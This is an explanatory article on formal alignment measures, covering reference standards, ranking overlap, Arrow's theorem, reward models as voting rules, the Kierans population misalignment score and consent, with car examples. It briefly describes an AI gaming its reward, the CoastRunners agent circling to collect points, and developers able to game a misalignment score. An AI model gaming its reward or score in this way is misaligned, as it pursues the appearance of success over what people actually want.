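# Formal measures of whether an AI system's behaviour matches a human standard

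## What a measure of alignment consists of

In artificial intelligence research, alignment is the match between an AI system and what people want of it, though researchers define the word in different ways. Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, observe that most earlier work treats misalignment as a global characteristic of a system, often a binary one. An alignment measure, by contrast, is a rule that takes a system and a reference standard and returns a number for how well the two match. The reference standard can be a person's preferences, people's recorded decisions, a set of values or a written document.

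Any measure of alignment has five parts: the observations of the system, the reference standard, a function that compares the two, the situations over which to average the comparison, and the threshold for accepting the result. A proposal can leave some of these unstated, but anyone who computes a score has to specify them.

### A car that must be safe and quick

*Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023) uses a toy model of an autonomous vehicle. The vehicle is in one of three states (safe, unsafe, accident) and can drive slowly or fast. People want it to be both safe and efficient, and the two candidate rules are to always drive slowly or to drive fast when safe. This model is enough to introduce four terms.

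A value is a desirable goal, such as safety, that makes some states of the world preferable to others by some amount. A norm is a rule that permits, forbids or changes actions. For example, "always drive slowly" forbids driving fast. A 20% income tax, another example from Barez and Torr, changes the effect of paying a salary, so a payment of 100 adds only 80 to the recipient's money.

A policy is the rule by which a system chooses an action in each situation. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a map from each state to a probability distribution over actions, so a policy might brake for an amber light nine times in ten. A reward function represents a goal by giving a number to each outcome or step. Training searches for a policy with a high expected sum of these numbers over a trip.

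### The five parts

An evaluator of a self-driving car can read its reward function, inspect the norms its makers built in, or record how it drives. Evaluators of language models usually observe written answers. In *SpecEval* (2025), for example, a second language model grades the answers against the developer's published specification. Different kinds of observation can lead to different conclusions about the same system. A car with a sensible reward function can still drive badly because its training failed. A poor reward function can also go unnoticed for years if the car never meets the situation that would make it drive dangerously.

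Lawmakers have already worded a reference standard for automated driving. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, in its section *Statement of safety principles* (2024), calls for principles that secure a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". A United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, which also require performance that matches or exceeds that of a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

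A standard stated in words must be defined precisely before anyone can compute with it. Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues, in *Public perceptions on safety automated vehicles*, a study for the UK's Department for Transport, report that consultation and research had revealed no clear definition of the British safety benchmark for automated vehicles. The Scottish Law Commission considered three candidates: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident, and safer than the average human driver. The average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a car could beat it and still drive worse than a careful person. People also disagree about what they want from a car, and Knox and colleagues count passengers, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians and nearby residents among those with a stake.

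The comparison function can be as simple as subtracting one crash rate from another. Combining two values is harder. Suppose a measure takes off 10 points for each near miss and 1 point for each minute. A 20-minute trip with one near miss loses 30 points and a 35-minute trip with none loses 35, so the trip with the near miss scores better. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) avoids this trade-off by ranking safety above progress, and progress above comfort. But a strict ranking favours a car that never leaves the garage, because that car is the safest. Regulators have not settled on one method either. A British proposal of May 2026, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would have manufacturers explain how they apply the human-driver standard, and it allows both approaches based on a reference driver and approaches based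 on behaviour.

The choice of situations can reverse a result. Suppose human drivers have 2 crashes per million kilometres in clear weather and 6 in snow, while a self-driving car has 1 and 12. If 5% of the driving is in snow, people average 2.2 crashes and the car 1.55, so the car is safer. If 20% is in snow, people average 2.8 and the car 3.2. The British safety charity RoSPA warned that aggregate comparisons with human drivers risk masking important differences, since people's driving varies with experience, impairment and conditions.

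Tests of language models involve the same choice. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6*, a page of safety results, uses prompts from cases that earlier models handled poorly, and the company cautions that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Another OpenAI test uses 596 prompts, all about simple, everyday scenarios. The same model could do badly on the first set and well on the second.

The last part of a measure is the threshold. The UN rule states its threshold in words ("match or exceed") but apparently not in figures. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft rule, describes a "safety assurance" approach that does not rely on explicitly stated performance metrics. Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system and show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk.

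*On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (2020) instead includes a numerical tolerance for failure in its definition of alignment. It uses a verifier, a function that returns 1 for a sequence of events that is aligned with human interests and 0 for one that is not. Behaviour is δ-aligned if a sequence drawn at random passes with probability 1 − δ. With δ = 0.001, one sequence in a thousand may fail. The paper equates the usual verbal idea of alignment with δ = 0, which no finite number of tests could confirm. The standard behind the threshold is less precise than the threshold itself because, as the paper concedes, people often have an intuitive notion of the verifier but find it hard to express efficiently as a computer function.

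### Goals and competence

A self-driving car can crash because it has the wrong goal or because it pursues the right goal badly. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a definition in 2018 that counts only the first as a failure of alignment. He called an AI system A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". The definition concerns motives and leaves out knowledge and ability. In his example, an assistant goes out to buy apples because it believes H likes them, when H actually prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned, because it is trying to do what H wants.

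A car that aims to get its passenger home safely but misjudges black ice is aligned but not competent. A car that drives skilfully over ice to save two minutes, when its passenger would gladly have arrived later, is competent but not aligned. Better sensors would improve the first car's driving but not its alignment.

Whether a measure can distinguish these failures depends on what the evaluator observes, and a crash count alone is not enough. Knox and colleagues ran into this problem when they reviewed research on cars that learn to drive by reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error guided by rewards. They examined eight papers closely for one common design fault, and only three of these reported how the trained cars scored on the reward function used to train them. Without that score, readers have trouble judging how much imperfect training contributed to frequent collisions and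 how much the reward function itself did.

Christiano admits that his definition is imprecise. It is unclear what counts as a motive in a machine-learning system, and he thinks it is a mistake to infer the motive from the training objective, just as it would be wrong to say that humans have an incentive to maximise reproductive fitness because natural selection optimised them for it. He finds "what H wants" even more problematic. Some researchers also resist such a narrow definition because it treats several problems they consider urgent, such as protecting people's values from manipulation by other AI systems, as matters of competence. The distinction between competence and motive is still useful for measurement, because the remedy for a failure of competence is more training or better sensors, while the remedy for a failure of motive is a different goal.

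### Alignment as overlap between rankings

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), from the AI company Anthropic, gives an early informal account of alignment as the degree of overlap between how two agents rank outcomes. An agent whose only desire is to see another agent's desires satisfied is maximally aligned with that agent. It may still fail to do what the other wants because it has a mistaken belief or cannot carry out the action, which is Christiano's distinction again.

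Askell and colleagues call the account vague. They say it leaves open which orderings matter (people's actual preferences, idealised preferences, their wellbeing or an ethical ranking) and how far these orderings are objective. It also leaves open whether the system should match its users, its developers or humanity, and how it should combine their rankings when they differ. Two further open questions are what "overlap" means and how many different agents would count as maximally aligned. Most of these questions concern the reference standard. Only the one about overlap concerns the comparison function, and none concerns the situations or the threshold. Askell and colleagues do not treat certainty on these points as necessary for progress, but they note that training a system may involve choices that implicitly assume answers.

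Knox and colleagues test reward functions with three outcomes of a trip: the car arrives, it stays parked, or it crashes halfway. These outcomes can also illustrate the question about overlap. A person might rank them in that order, and two cars might each have their own ranking.

| | Best | Middle | Worst | Same first choice as the person? | Pairs ordered as the person orders them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
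| Person | arrive | stay parked | crash | | |
| Car A | arrive | crash | stay parked | yes | 2 of 3 |
| Car B | stay parked | arrive | crash | no | 2 of 3 |

Both overlap measures are reasonable. Car A matches perfectly on first choice and car B not at all, but they tie at two thirds on pairs. Each car has one pair wrong, but car B's error only keeps it parked, while car A ranks a crash above staying parked. Car A's ranking is also plausible. Knox and colleagues could estimate the totals for nine published reward functions, and seven of them gave the crash a higher total than the parked car (one of the nine came from a racing video game).

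With a fourth outcome, the two measures can rank the cars in opposite orders. Suppose the person prefers arriving on time, then arriving late, then staying parked, then crashing. A car that also ranks arriving on time first but reverses the other three gets 3 of the 6 pairs right. A car that swaps only the two arrivals gets 5 of the 6 pairs right but has the wrong first choice.

*Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (Li, 2026) develops the share of pairs into a measure for language models. Each test item is a prompt with two responses, one of which the reference prefers, and the measure A is the probability that the model scores the preferred response higher. Rescaling it as 2A − 1 gives 1 for full agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and a negative number if the model systematically prefers the wrong response. Both cars in the table would get 1/3.

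Comparing pairs of outcomes or first choices doesn't measure how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose two reward functions both give 10 for arriving and 0 for staying parked, but one gives −10 for a crash and the other −10,000. Both rank the outcomes in the same order as the person does, so both score perfectly on the two measures. But setting off has a higher expected reward than staying parked if the chance of a crash is below 1 in 2 under the first function, and only if it is below 1 in 1,001 under the second.

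Knox and colleagues computed such break-even points for the nine published reward functions. None of them, including the two that had ranked the crash and the parked car correctly, required safer driving than the researchers' rough estimate for a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. To detect this, a measure has to use the sizes of the rewards, as distances between reward functions do, or the size of the gap between two scores, which Li offers alongside the share of pairs.

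### What a number adds to a verdict

A verdict of "misaligned" applies to both cars in the table, so it does not help a buyer choose between them. A number allows comparison as long as the other parts of the measure stay fixed, but they often differ between research groups. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that AI evaluation has no general theory of measurement to set common standards, which makes claims of superior reasoning or safety hard to compare across models and groups.

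Comparisons are more reliable within one developer's tests, where scores can show change over time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* gives scores for four versions of one model line on difficult prompts about violent illicit behaviour. Versions 5.1, 5.2, 5.3 and 5.5 scored 0.921, 0.959, 0.925 and 0.934, where higher is better. A verdict of "mostly compliant" would have fitted all four and hidden the fall after version 5.2. OpenAI notes that the results vary somewhat, so the final rise of 0.009 may mean very little.

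A number also lets people fix the threshold before the test, when nobody yet knows which systems will pass, but they still have to choose the threshold themselves. Kierans and colleagues, whose misalignment score starts at 0 for a group of agents with fully compatible goals, quote an earlier question about where one could draw the line between "not very well aligned" and "misaligned". People also have to allow for sampling error. In an example from Li, a model orders 720 of 1,000 independently drawn pairs correctly, and a conservative bound puts the true rate between 0.677 and 0.763 with 95% confidence. A pass mark of 0.70 would fall inside that range, so this test would not show whether the model's true rate meets it. Reducing the error to 0.02 either way would require 4,612 pairs under the same bound.

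*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that it is impossible in principle to measure degrees of misalignment for sufficiently complex objectives. Developers train systems on a proxy for what people really want. If anyone could reliably measure the gap between the two, developers could use that measure to design a better proxy. Since nobody can, the paper argues, benchmarks of complex alignment problems are circular.

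This argument is strong when the reference standard is everything people value. It is much weaker when the standard is something people have already recorded, such as the crash rate of careful drivers on a given set of roads, because an evaluator can make that comparison without knowing everything people want. But the resulting score measures only crashes on those roads, and doesn't show whether a low crash rate is what people wanted from the car.

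## Why a human standard is hard to specify

Whether a low crash rate is what people wanted from a car depends on what "wanted" means. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six possible standards: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences (what they chose in the past), informed preferences, interests (what would be good for them) and moral values. These can conflict even when a system serves only one person.

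### Six candidates

A system that does exactly what a person tells it to do can still fail to do what the person intended. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and he got it. In Gabriel's modern example, researchers wanted a program to complete the course in the boat-racing game CoastRunners but trained it to maximise its score, and it circled endlessly to collect points without finishing the race.

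A system that follows intentions needs background knowledge that instructions leave out. For example, it has to know that an order to fetch something quickly does not permit breaking down a door. Intentions can also differ from revealed preferences, the preferences that a person's behaviour suggests. A commuter might tell her self-driving car that she intends to leave work at six every day, but usually leave at eight. The car would arrive at six if it followed her intention and at eight if it followed her revealed preference.

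A system can observe revealed preferences and respond to them without waiting for orders. But people sometimes choose things that harm them, because of addiction or ignorance. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the milder example of a person who clicks on a link without benefiting from it. A person's informed preferences are what she would want if she were rational and knew the facts. If a commuter drives home by the same road every day, unaware that it has a dangerous junction, her revealed preference is for that road, but her informed preference is probably for another.

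Better information corrects mistakes but not harmful goals. Gabriel cites David Hume's view that a person can reason well, know all the facts and still have any goal, including harming himself. He also mentions someone who devotes his life to counting the blades of grass in a field, harming his health and relationships. If this man still wanted to count knowing all the facts, a system that followed his informed preferences would help him do it, while one that served his interests would not. Some philosophers reply that a worthless goal is itself irrational, but they do not agree on which goals reason requires.

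Gabriel sees less disagreement about interests, because most people accept that health, security, education and relationships make a life go well. But interests can conflict with morality. Theft may benefit the thief, and a society may prevent violence by punishing an innocent person. A system that served only those interests could help with these acts, whereas one that followed moral values would refuse.

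Under the last candidate, the system does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. Gabriel favours principles of this kind because they can combine the other candidates. For instance, a system could follow its user's directions unless doing so would harm someone else. *Position* (2024) follows him in making human values the main goal of alignment. But "values" leaves most of the content open. Gabriel lists possibilities including the interests of everyone with priority for the worst-off, an ideal of virtue, and an ethic built on human relationships. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that his definition is too vague to put into practice. It proposes treating values as the criteria people use to make choices, excluding criteria that are only a means to something else. Researchers could then ask people about particular choices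 and study which criteria they used.

The candidate standards also differ in how easily an evaluator can record them. A log contains a user's instructions and clicks, but nobody can observe what a person would want with full information. Gabriel argues against relying on instructions, intentions or revealed preferences alone, so he has the least confidence in the standards that are easiest to record. In practice, developers rely heavily on people's preferences, according to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, even though researchers increasingly agree that revealed preferences are not enough.

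### Four ways a standard can fail

Whichever candidate an evaluator chooses, the standard may be incomplete, ambiguous, out of date or disputed. Each problem affects a score differently.

An incomplete standard gives no answer in some situations. People's choices, for example, contain little information about emergencies, because few people have had to make a choice in one. For language models, the gaps are unavoidable. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can write down the full range of desirable behaviour, because people's judgements depend on tacit knowledge and subtle trade-offs. People are much better at recognising a good answer than at defining one, which is why developers train models on human judgements of particular answers.

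Gaps in a standard make a compliance score less certain than it looks. Suppose a standard covers 900 of 1,000 test situations and a system complies in 880 of them. The evaluator can report a compliance rate of 98%. If people later decided what they wanted in the other 100 situations, the rate over all 1,000 could be anywhere from 88% to 98%.

Whether a system meets an ambiguous standard depends on how the standard is read. Suppose a bank's system applies the same income rule to everyone, and approves 60 of 100 applicants from one district and 40 of 100 from another. It passes if "fair" means using the same process for everyone, but fails if "fair" means producing similar outcomes. Gabriel discusses a review of 84 ethics documents on AI that found convergence on five principles (transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy) but substantial differences over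 what the principles meant and how to implement them. More precise wording helps only up to a point, since a clause can give the wrong result when a grader reads it literally. People's behaviour is ambiguous too, because the same choices can fit many different goals.

A standard can also change after the evaluator has recorded it. If a system gives the approved answer to 90 of 100 questions, and people then change their minds about 15 of those 90, its score falls to 75 even though the system has not changed. Gabriel thinks it would be a mistake to tie AI too closely to present morality, because people in the past accepted serious injustices and people today may be making similar errors.

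A newer standard is not always a better one. The economist Amartya Sen observed that people who have had few opportunities may come to accept deprivation and want less. A system judged by how well it satisfies preferences could score better only because people had lowered their expectations.

Disagreement differs from ambiguity because people can understand a rule in the same way and still disagree about whether to adopt it. The political philosopher John Rawls argued that reasonable people will continue to hold conflicting beliefs about how to live, and that evidence and argument alone will not resolve these conflicts. According to Halpern and colleagues, training methods for language models usually treat conflicting judgements as noisy observations of a single correct answer. If the conflict is noise, more data will reduce it. But if 60% of people want one answer and 40% want another, asking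 ten times as many people only gives a more precise estimate of the same split.

Developers can fill gaps, define terms and repeat a survey every year, but none of these steps removes disagreement, so they need some way to combine what different people want.

### Arrow's theorem

The obvious method is to combine everyone's rankings into one. Suppose three people share a self-driving car and rank three driving styles as follows.

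| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | slow | medium | fast |
| Ben | medium | fast | slow |
| Chloe | fast | slow | medium |

Ana and Chloe prefer slow to medium, Ana and Ben prefer medium to fast, and Ben and Chloe prefer fast to slow. Each of these preferences wins by two votes to one, so the majority's preferences form a cycle and no style beats both of the others. The Marquis de Condorcet published this paradox in 1785.

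In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble is not specific to majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the modern version. It concerns a fixed set of alternatives and a fixed, finite group of people, each of whom ranks the alternatives from best to worst, with ties allowed. A procedure takes these rankings and produces a preference for the group. Arrow imposed five conditions on it:

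- Unrestricted domain: the procedure works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, so does the group.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the group always shares, whatever the others want.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's preference between x and y depends only on how individuals rank x and y against each other.

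The theorem states that if there are more than two alternatives, no procedure can meet all five conditions for every set of preferences people might have. A group can still have a sensible ranking in particular cases. For example, if Ana, Ben and Chloe all had the same ranking, the car could use it. But a developer who promises to align a system with "humanity's preferences", and who has only rankings to work with, has to give up at least one condition.

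Many developers already combine people's preferences using a voting rule, perhaps without noticing. To train a language model on human feedback, they usually ask people to compare pairs of responses and then fit a reward model, a program that scores responses so that the gap between two scores predicts how often people prefer one to the other. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and complete freedom in setting the scores, the standard version of this method, the Bradley–Terry model, ranks responses as the Borda voting rule would, by the share of comparisons each would win against a randomly drawn rival. Real training has limited data and less freedom, so it only approximates this rule.

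Borda scores violate independence, meaning that adding an answer can reverse the ranking of two others even when nobody's preference between those two changes. Suppose three of five people prefer answer A to answer B. A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 40%, so A ranks first. If we then add a paraphrase of B that all five people like slightly less than the original, A still wins 60% against each rival. B wins 40% against A and 100% against its paraphrase, so its average rises to 70% and it overtakes A. Halpern and colleagues regard this sensitivity to near-duplicates as a particular problem for language models, because a model can produce many versions of one answer.

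Some developers first reduce the votes on each pair to a majority verdict. Training then ranks answers by how many pairwise contests they win, which is known as the Copeland rule. In the example, A wins two contests, B wins one and the paraphrase wins none, so A stays first. Reducing the votes this way looks like routine data preparation, but it can change which answer the model learns to prefer.

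### Replies to the theorem

One reply is to collect more information than rankings. Suppose each person gives the driving styles points out of 10.

| | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Chloe | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 13 | 18 | 14 |

The rankings are the same as before, but the totals put medium first, fast second and slow third. Sen extended Arrow's framework to cardinal information like this, which shows how strongly people prefer one option to another. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) notes that researchers have since studied other inputs, such as approvals and grades.

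Arrow deliberately left out the strength of preferences. He thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's, because nobody can say how strong Chloe's preference must be to outweigh Ana's. If Chloe cares about the car twice as much as her points indicate, her points should be doubled to 6, 0 and 20, and fast then wins with 24 points. Points avoid Arrow's impossibility result only if a point means the same thing to everyone, and an evaluator would have to defend that assumption.

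Another reply is that some combinations of preferences never occur. Driving styles range from slow to fast, and most people like a speed less the further it is from their favourite. Such preferences are called single-peaked. Ana's and Ben's rankings fit this pattern, but Chloe's does not, because she likes both extremes better than the middle. If she ranked the styles fast, medium, slow instead, majority voting would produce the ranking medium, fast, slow. The economist Duncan Black proved that single-peaked preferences prevent cycles of this kind.

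Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, points out that no order of the three options along the line makes all three rankings in the original example single-peaked. A person with single-peaked preferences never ranks the middle option last, but in the example every option is someone's last choice. This reply therefore works for questions that people see along a single dimension, such as speed, but is less promising for a language model's answers to moral questions, which can differ in many ways at once.

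Gabriel replies differently, arguing that the task is to find principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair, not the true moral theory or a ranking of everything. The most familiar of the procedures he considers is to look for principles that people already share, even if for different reasons. His main example is human rights, which some people support because they consider life sacred and others because these rights reduce harm. But the rights with the widest support, such as protection from violence, leave most decisions open. Rights to goods such as health care would give an AI system more guidance, but fewer people around the world support them.

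A second procedure uses Rawls's "veil of ignorance". People imagine choosing principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society, so that they cannot favour themselves. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe, and might also want opportunities for human control and insist that AI benefit the worst-off. These are conjectures, since nobody has made this choice. He also expects that people would choose different principles for a personal assistant than for a system that runs public services.

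People could also discuss and vote on the principles. Unlike a thought experiment, a vote can show that people have actually endorsed them. But a vote among three or more sets of principles can run into the same paradoxes as a vote among driving styles, as Gabriel acknowledges. Like Sen, he treats designing voting rules as an art with no perfect solution.

A fair procedure would give an evaluator a standard, but not necessarily a precise one. Vague principles are easier to agree on, and Gabriel quotes a critic of AI ethics codes who warns that consensus on high-level principles can hide deep disagreement. When it does, whoever applies the principles to a particular case has to settle the dispute.

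### Misalignment as conflict within a population

Kierans and colleagues measure the disagreement itself, so they don't need a combined ranking. They treat misalignment as a property of a whole population, which can include humans and AI systems, because people are often misaligned with one another. In an earlier workshop paper, Kierans and colleagues sum up the approach in the question "aligned with whom, and on what?" Their example is Facebook's AI, which may be aligned with shareholders who want the company to gain value, and even with foreign propagandists, but misaligned with many users.

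The measure divides life into problem areas, such as buying groceries or avoiding collisions. An agent holds at most one goal in each area. Every pair of goals has a conflict probability, from 0 if they are compatible to 1 if they exclude each other. An agent without a goal conflicts with nobody. Misalignment in an area is the probability that two different agents, drawn at random, hold conflicting goals.

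The calculation is simplest when all the goals exclude each other. If n agents split into groups by goal, the score is

misalignment = (sum of 2 × size of one group × size of the other, over all pairs of groups) ÷ (n × (n − 1)).

The denominator counts every way to draw one agent and then another, and the numerator counts the draws that produce a conflict. With six people on one side and four on the other, there are 2 × 6 × 4 = 48 conflicting draws out of 10 × 9 = 90. The table shows how the score changes when an AI joins these ten people.

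| Population | Conflicting draws | All draws | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 people against 4 | 48 | 90 | 0.53 |
| The same, plus an AI that joins the majority | 56 | 110 | 0.51 |
| The same, plus an AI that joins the minority | 60 | 110 | 0.55 |
| The same, plus an AI with no goal | 48 | 110 | 0.44 |
| 5 people against 5 | 50 | 90 | 0.56 |

The score is highest when the agents are evenly divided. Kierans and colleagues give its upper limit as (k − 1)/k for k goals, which is 0.5 for two goals, but this limit holds only for large populations. Their appendix gives the exact maximum for an even split of n agents as n(k − 1)/(k(n − 1)). With two goals, this is 0.56 for the even split of ten people, 0.5005 for a thousand agents, and 1 for two agents with opposite goals. These values exceed 0.5 because an agent cannot be drawn twice, so each agent can be paired with slightly more opponents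 than allies. The workshop version allowed the same agent to be drawn twice and divided by n², which gives exactly 0.5 for any even split between two goals.

To combine several problem areas, the measure uses a weight between 0 and 1 for how much each agent cares about each area. It multiplies the conflict between two agents by the geometric mean of their weights (the square root of their product), then averages over all pairs and all areas. A conflict therefore counts for little if either agent hardly cares about the area. For example, weights of 1 and 0.04 have a geometric mean of 0.2, whereas their ordinary average is 0.52.

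### Simulations and case studies

Kierans and colleagues ran five simulations with artificial agents. When they assigned three conflicting goals at random, the score varied widely in small populations but settled as the population grew. The number of problem areas did not affect the value at which it settled. The score rose with the number of goals per area, k, towards (k − 1)/k. In another simulation, they varied the share of 1,000 agents that held one particular goal, and the score peaked when all goals had equal support.

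They also lowered the weight that one group gave to its goal in a single area. Setting the weight to zero removed all misalignment in that area when there were two goals, but it cannot when there are four, because the other three groups still conflict with one another. By the formula, a large population split evenly among four goals has a misalignment of 0.75, which falls to 0.375 when one group's weight is zero.

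The last simulation varied the level of conflict, and populations with the same average conflict had similar scores however the conflict was spread across the areas. Total conflict in one area and none in another therefore scores about the same as moderate conflict in both, which may be a poor description if the first area is safety and the second is music. The simulations confirm that the formula behaves as its designers intended, but they contain no data about real people's goals.

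The first case study applies the measure to a shop's recommender system, with the customer, the retailer and the recommender as the three agents. For groceries, the customer wants convenience at a low price, the retailer wants profit and the recommender maximises the value of the basket at checkout. Kierans and colleagues set every conflict for groceries at 0.1. For household goods, the customer wants to avoid impulse buying and the retailer wants to clear its stock, while the recommender still maximises checkout value. They report misalignment of 0.09 for groceries, 0.42 for household goods (an average over three very different pairs of agents) and 0.26 overall.

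| Pair (household goods) | Conflict | Weights | Conflict × geometric mean of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer and retailer | 0.5 | 0.6 and 0.7 | 0.32 |
| Customer and recommender | 0.9 | 0.6 and 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Retailer and recommender | 0.3 | 0.7 and 1.0 | 0.25 |

A customer would care most about the 0.70, but the overall score of 0.26 doesn't show it. The result also depends on numbers that Kierans and colleagues chose for the example. If the customer's weight for avoiding impulse buying were 0.1 instead of 0.6, the household score would fall from 0.42 to 0.22, even though the recommender would behave the same way and late-night shoppers would waste just as much money.

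The second case study uses a scenario from the driving simulator CARLA in which an autonomous vehicle meets an unexpected pedestrian. The eight problem areas are events that both the vehicle and the pedestrian aim to avoid, such as hitting a pedestrian, running a red light or blocking the route. Kierans and colleagues derived the vehicle's weights from the simulator's penalties and estimated the pedestrian's weights. Avoiding a collision with a pedestrian has a weight of 0.50 for the vehicle and 0.99 for the pedestrian. Since both aim to avoid every event, Kierans and colleagues have to assume that the vehicle and the pedestrian conflict over how to avoid it.

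Even with that conflict set at its maximum, misalignment in a simulated population of 1,000 vehicles and pedestrians stayed low because the score is an average. For one vehicle and one pedestrian, the weighted conflict over pedestrian collisions is 0.70, but the average over all eight areas is 0.21 because the pedestrian cares little about most of the others. In an evenly mixed population, about half of all pairs consist of two vehicles or two pedestrians, who do not conflict, so the score is roughly 0.11. Kierans and colleagues confirmed that the low weights were responsible by setting them all to 1, which raises the score for an even mix to about 0.5. A regulator who saw only the 0.11 could easily miss a serious conflict over pedestrian collisions.

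### The advantage of joining the majority

The score measures conflict in a population, and most of that conflict may have nothing to do with the AI. If ten people all want the same thing and an AI wants the opposite, the formula gives 20/110, or 0.18. An AI that sides with six people against four gets 0.51, which is much worse, even though it agrees with most people.

The AI's influence on the score also shrinks as the population grows. When 600 people disagree with 400, the score changes by only 0.0004 depending on whether the AI joins the majority or the minority. An evaluator could measure how far the AI is from people by averaging only over the pairs that include the AI. The AI would then conflict with 40% of people if it joined the majority and 60% if it joined the minority, in both the small and the large population.

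Under either version, the AI scores better by taking the majority's side. This is reasonable for a shared thermostat but not where the majority wants to mistreat the minority, since the measure has no standard of right and wrong apart from the agents' goals. An AI with no goal scores better still, because the measure counts it as conflicting with nobody. Kierans and colleagues suggest that policymakers could require new frontier models to reach certain alignment scores. If a policy used the population score alone, developers could improve their scores by building systems that adopt the majority view or take no position, without helping the minority.

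Whoever computes the score also has to decide who belongs to the population. A system that matches one country's preferences may score well there and badly in a population drawn from the whole world. Kierans and colleagues list further simplifications in the model. It describes a single moment, although an evaluator can repeat it over time, and it ignores power relations and the ways different goals can support each other. It counts a recommender that serves millions of customers as one agent, just like each customer. It also allows only one goal per area, while a person may want to eat a cookie for pleasure and avoid it for health. They propose splitting the area into "consuming sugar" and "enjoying a cookie", but leave testing this to future work.

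### Agreement without authorisation

A population could have a misalignment score of 0 and still have a complaint. Suppose a landlord installs a system that controls the heating in every flat, and it happens to choose the temperatures that all the residents want. No goals conflict, so the score is 0, but the residents could object that nobody asked them whether a machine should control their heating.

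In *The Axiom of Consent*, a working paper, Farzulla (2026) argues that researchers should treat four questions separately: who controls a decision, whether the people affected have authorised that control, how well their objectives match, and how things turn out. People may fail to resist a system because they consented to it, because they have no way to leave, or because protesting would be too difficult or risky. An observer who sees no conflict cannot tell which of these reasons applies.

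Farzulla's principle is that nobody should be bound by a commitment they did not authorise, with each person's standing weighted by their stake in the outcome. An evaluator applies it by dividing the total stake of those who consent by the total stake of everyone affected. If three households have stakes of 5, 3 and 2 and only the first two agree to the heating system, the consenting share is 8/10. That would satisfy a two-thirds rule but not Farzulla's principle, which requires 10/10. The third household can withhold authorisation even if the system has chosen exactly the temperature the household likes.

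The consent rule has its own measurement problems. Someone has to decide who is affected and express their stakes in a common unit, and a yes or no does not distinguish enthusiastic consent from reluctant acceptance. Requiring everyone's agreement also gives each affected person a veto, which few institutions could accept for every decision. Farzulla separately proposed a formula that predicts friction between agents, partly from how well their objectives match. It did worse than a simpler model in the paper's simulations, but that result does not count against the consent rule, which is a claim about what makes a decision legitimate.

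Gabriel draws a similar distinction between principles that someone can justify and principles that people have actively endorsed. He thinks the second kind matters most for systems that make decisions on a national or international scale. An evaluator could compare temperatures to show that the residents and the heating system share a goal, but would need signed agreements or the record of a vote to show that the residents had authorised it.

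## Scoring rules of conduct by the values they promote

People who agree on a value, such as road safety, can compare rules of conduct, or norms, by scoring how far each one promotes it. Researchers who choose norms for software agents often start from such scores, but according to *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (2023), they rarely work out the mathematics behind them. The one exception it cites is *Value alignment* (2021), in which Sierra, Osman and colleagues calculate the score from what happens when agents follow the norm. Barez and Torr adapted this method to AI systems, and their car with two driving rules is an example of it.

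### From preferences to a score

The method describes the world as a set of states, with actions that move it from one state to another. A value is a person's preference between states. For each pair of states, the person rates, from −1 to 1, how much better or worse the later state is than the earlier one, judged by that value alone. A norm changes which moves can occur or where they lead. A path is a sequence of moves, each starting where the previous one ended.

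Barez and Torr score a norm in two steps. They average the preferences over the moves in each path, then average the results over all the paths that the norm leaves open:

alignment = (1 ÷ number of paths) × sum over all paths of (sum of preferences along the path ÷ number of moves in the path).

A positive score means that the world tends to improve, by the chosen value, when agents follow the norm. The relative score of two norms is one norm's alignment minus the other's. Sierra and colleagues use a slightly different average, dividing the sum of the preferences for every move on every path by the total number of moves, so a long path counts for more than a short one.

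Barez and Torr cover several values or several people by averaging the preferences with equal weights, which does not address the disputes about how to combine different people's preferences. Sierra and colleagues also allow other ways of combining preferences, but warn that the result may then depend on whether one combines them across values or across people first.

The score measures the rule, not whether the car follows it, so a car that breaks its speed rule may drive much worse than the score suggests.

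### Three taxes and four meanings of equality

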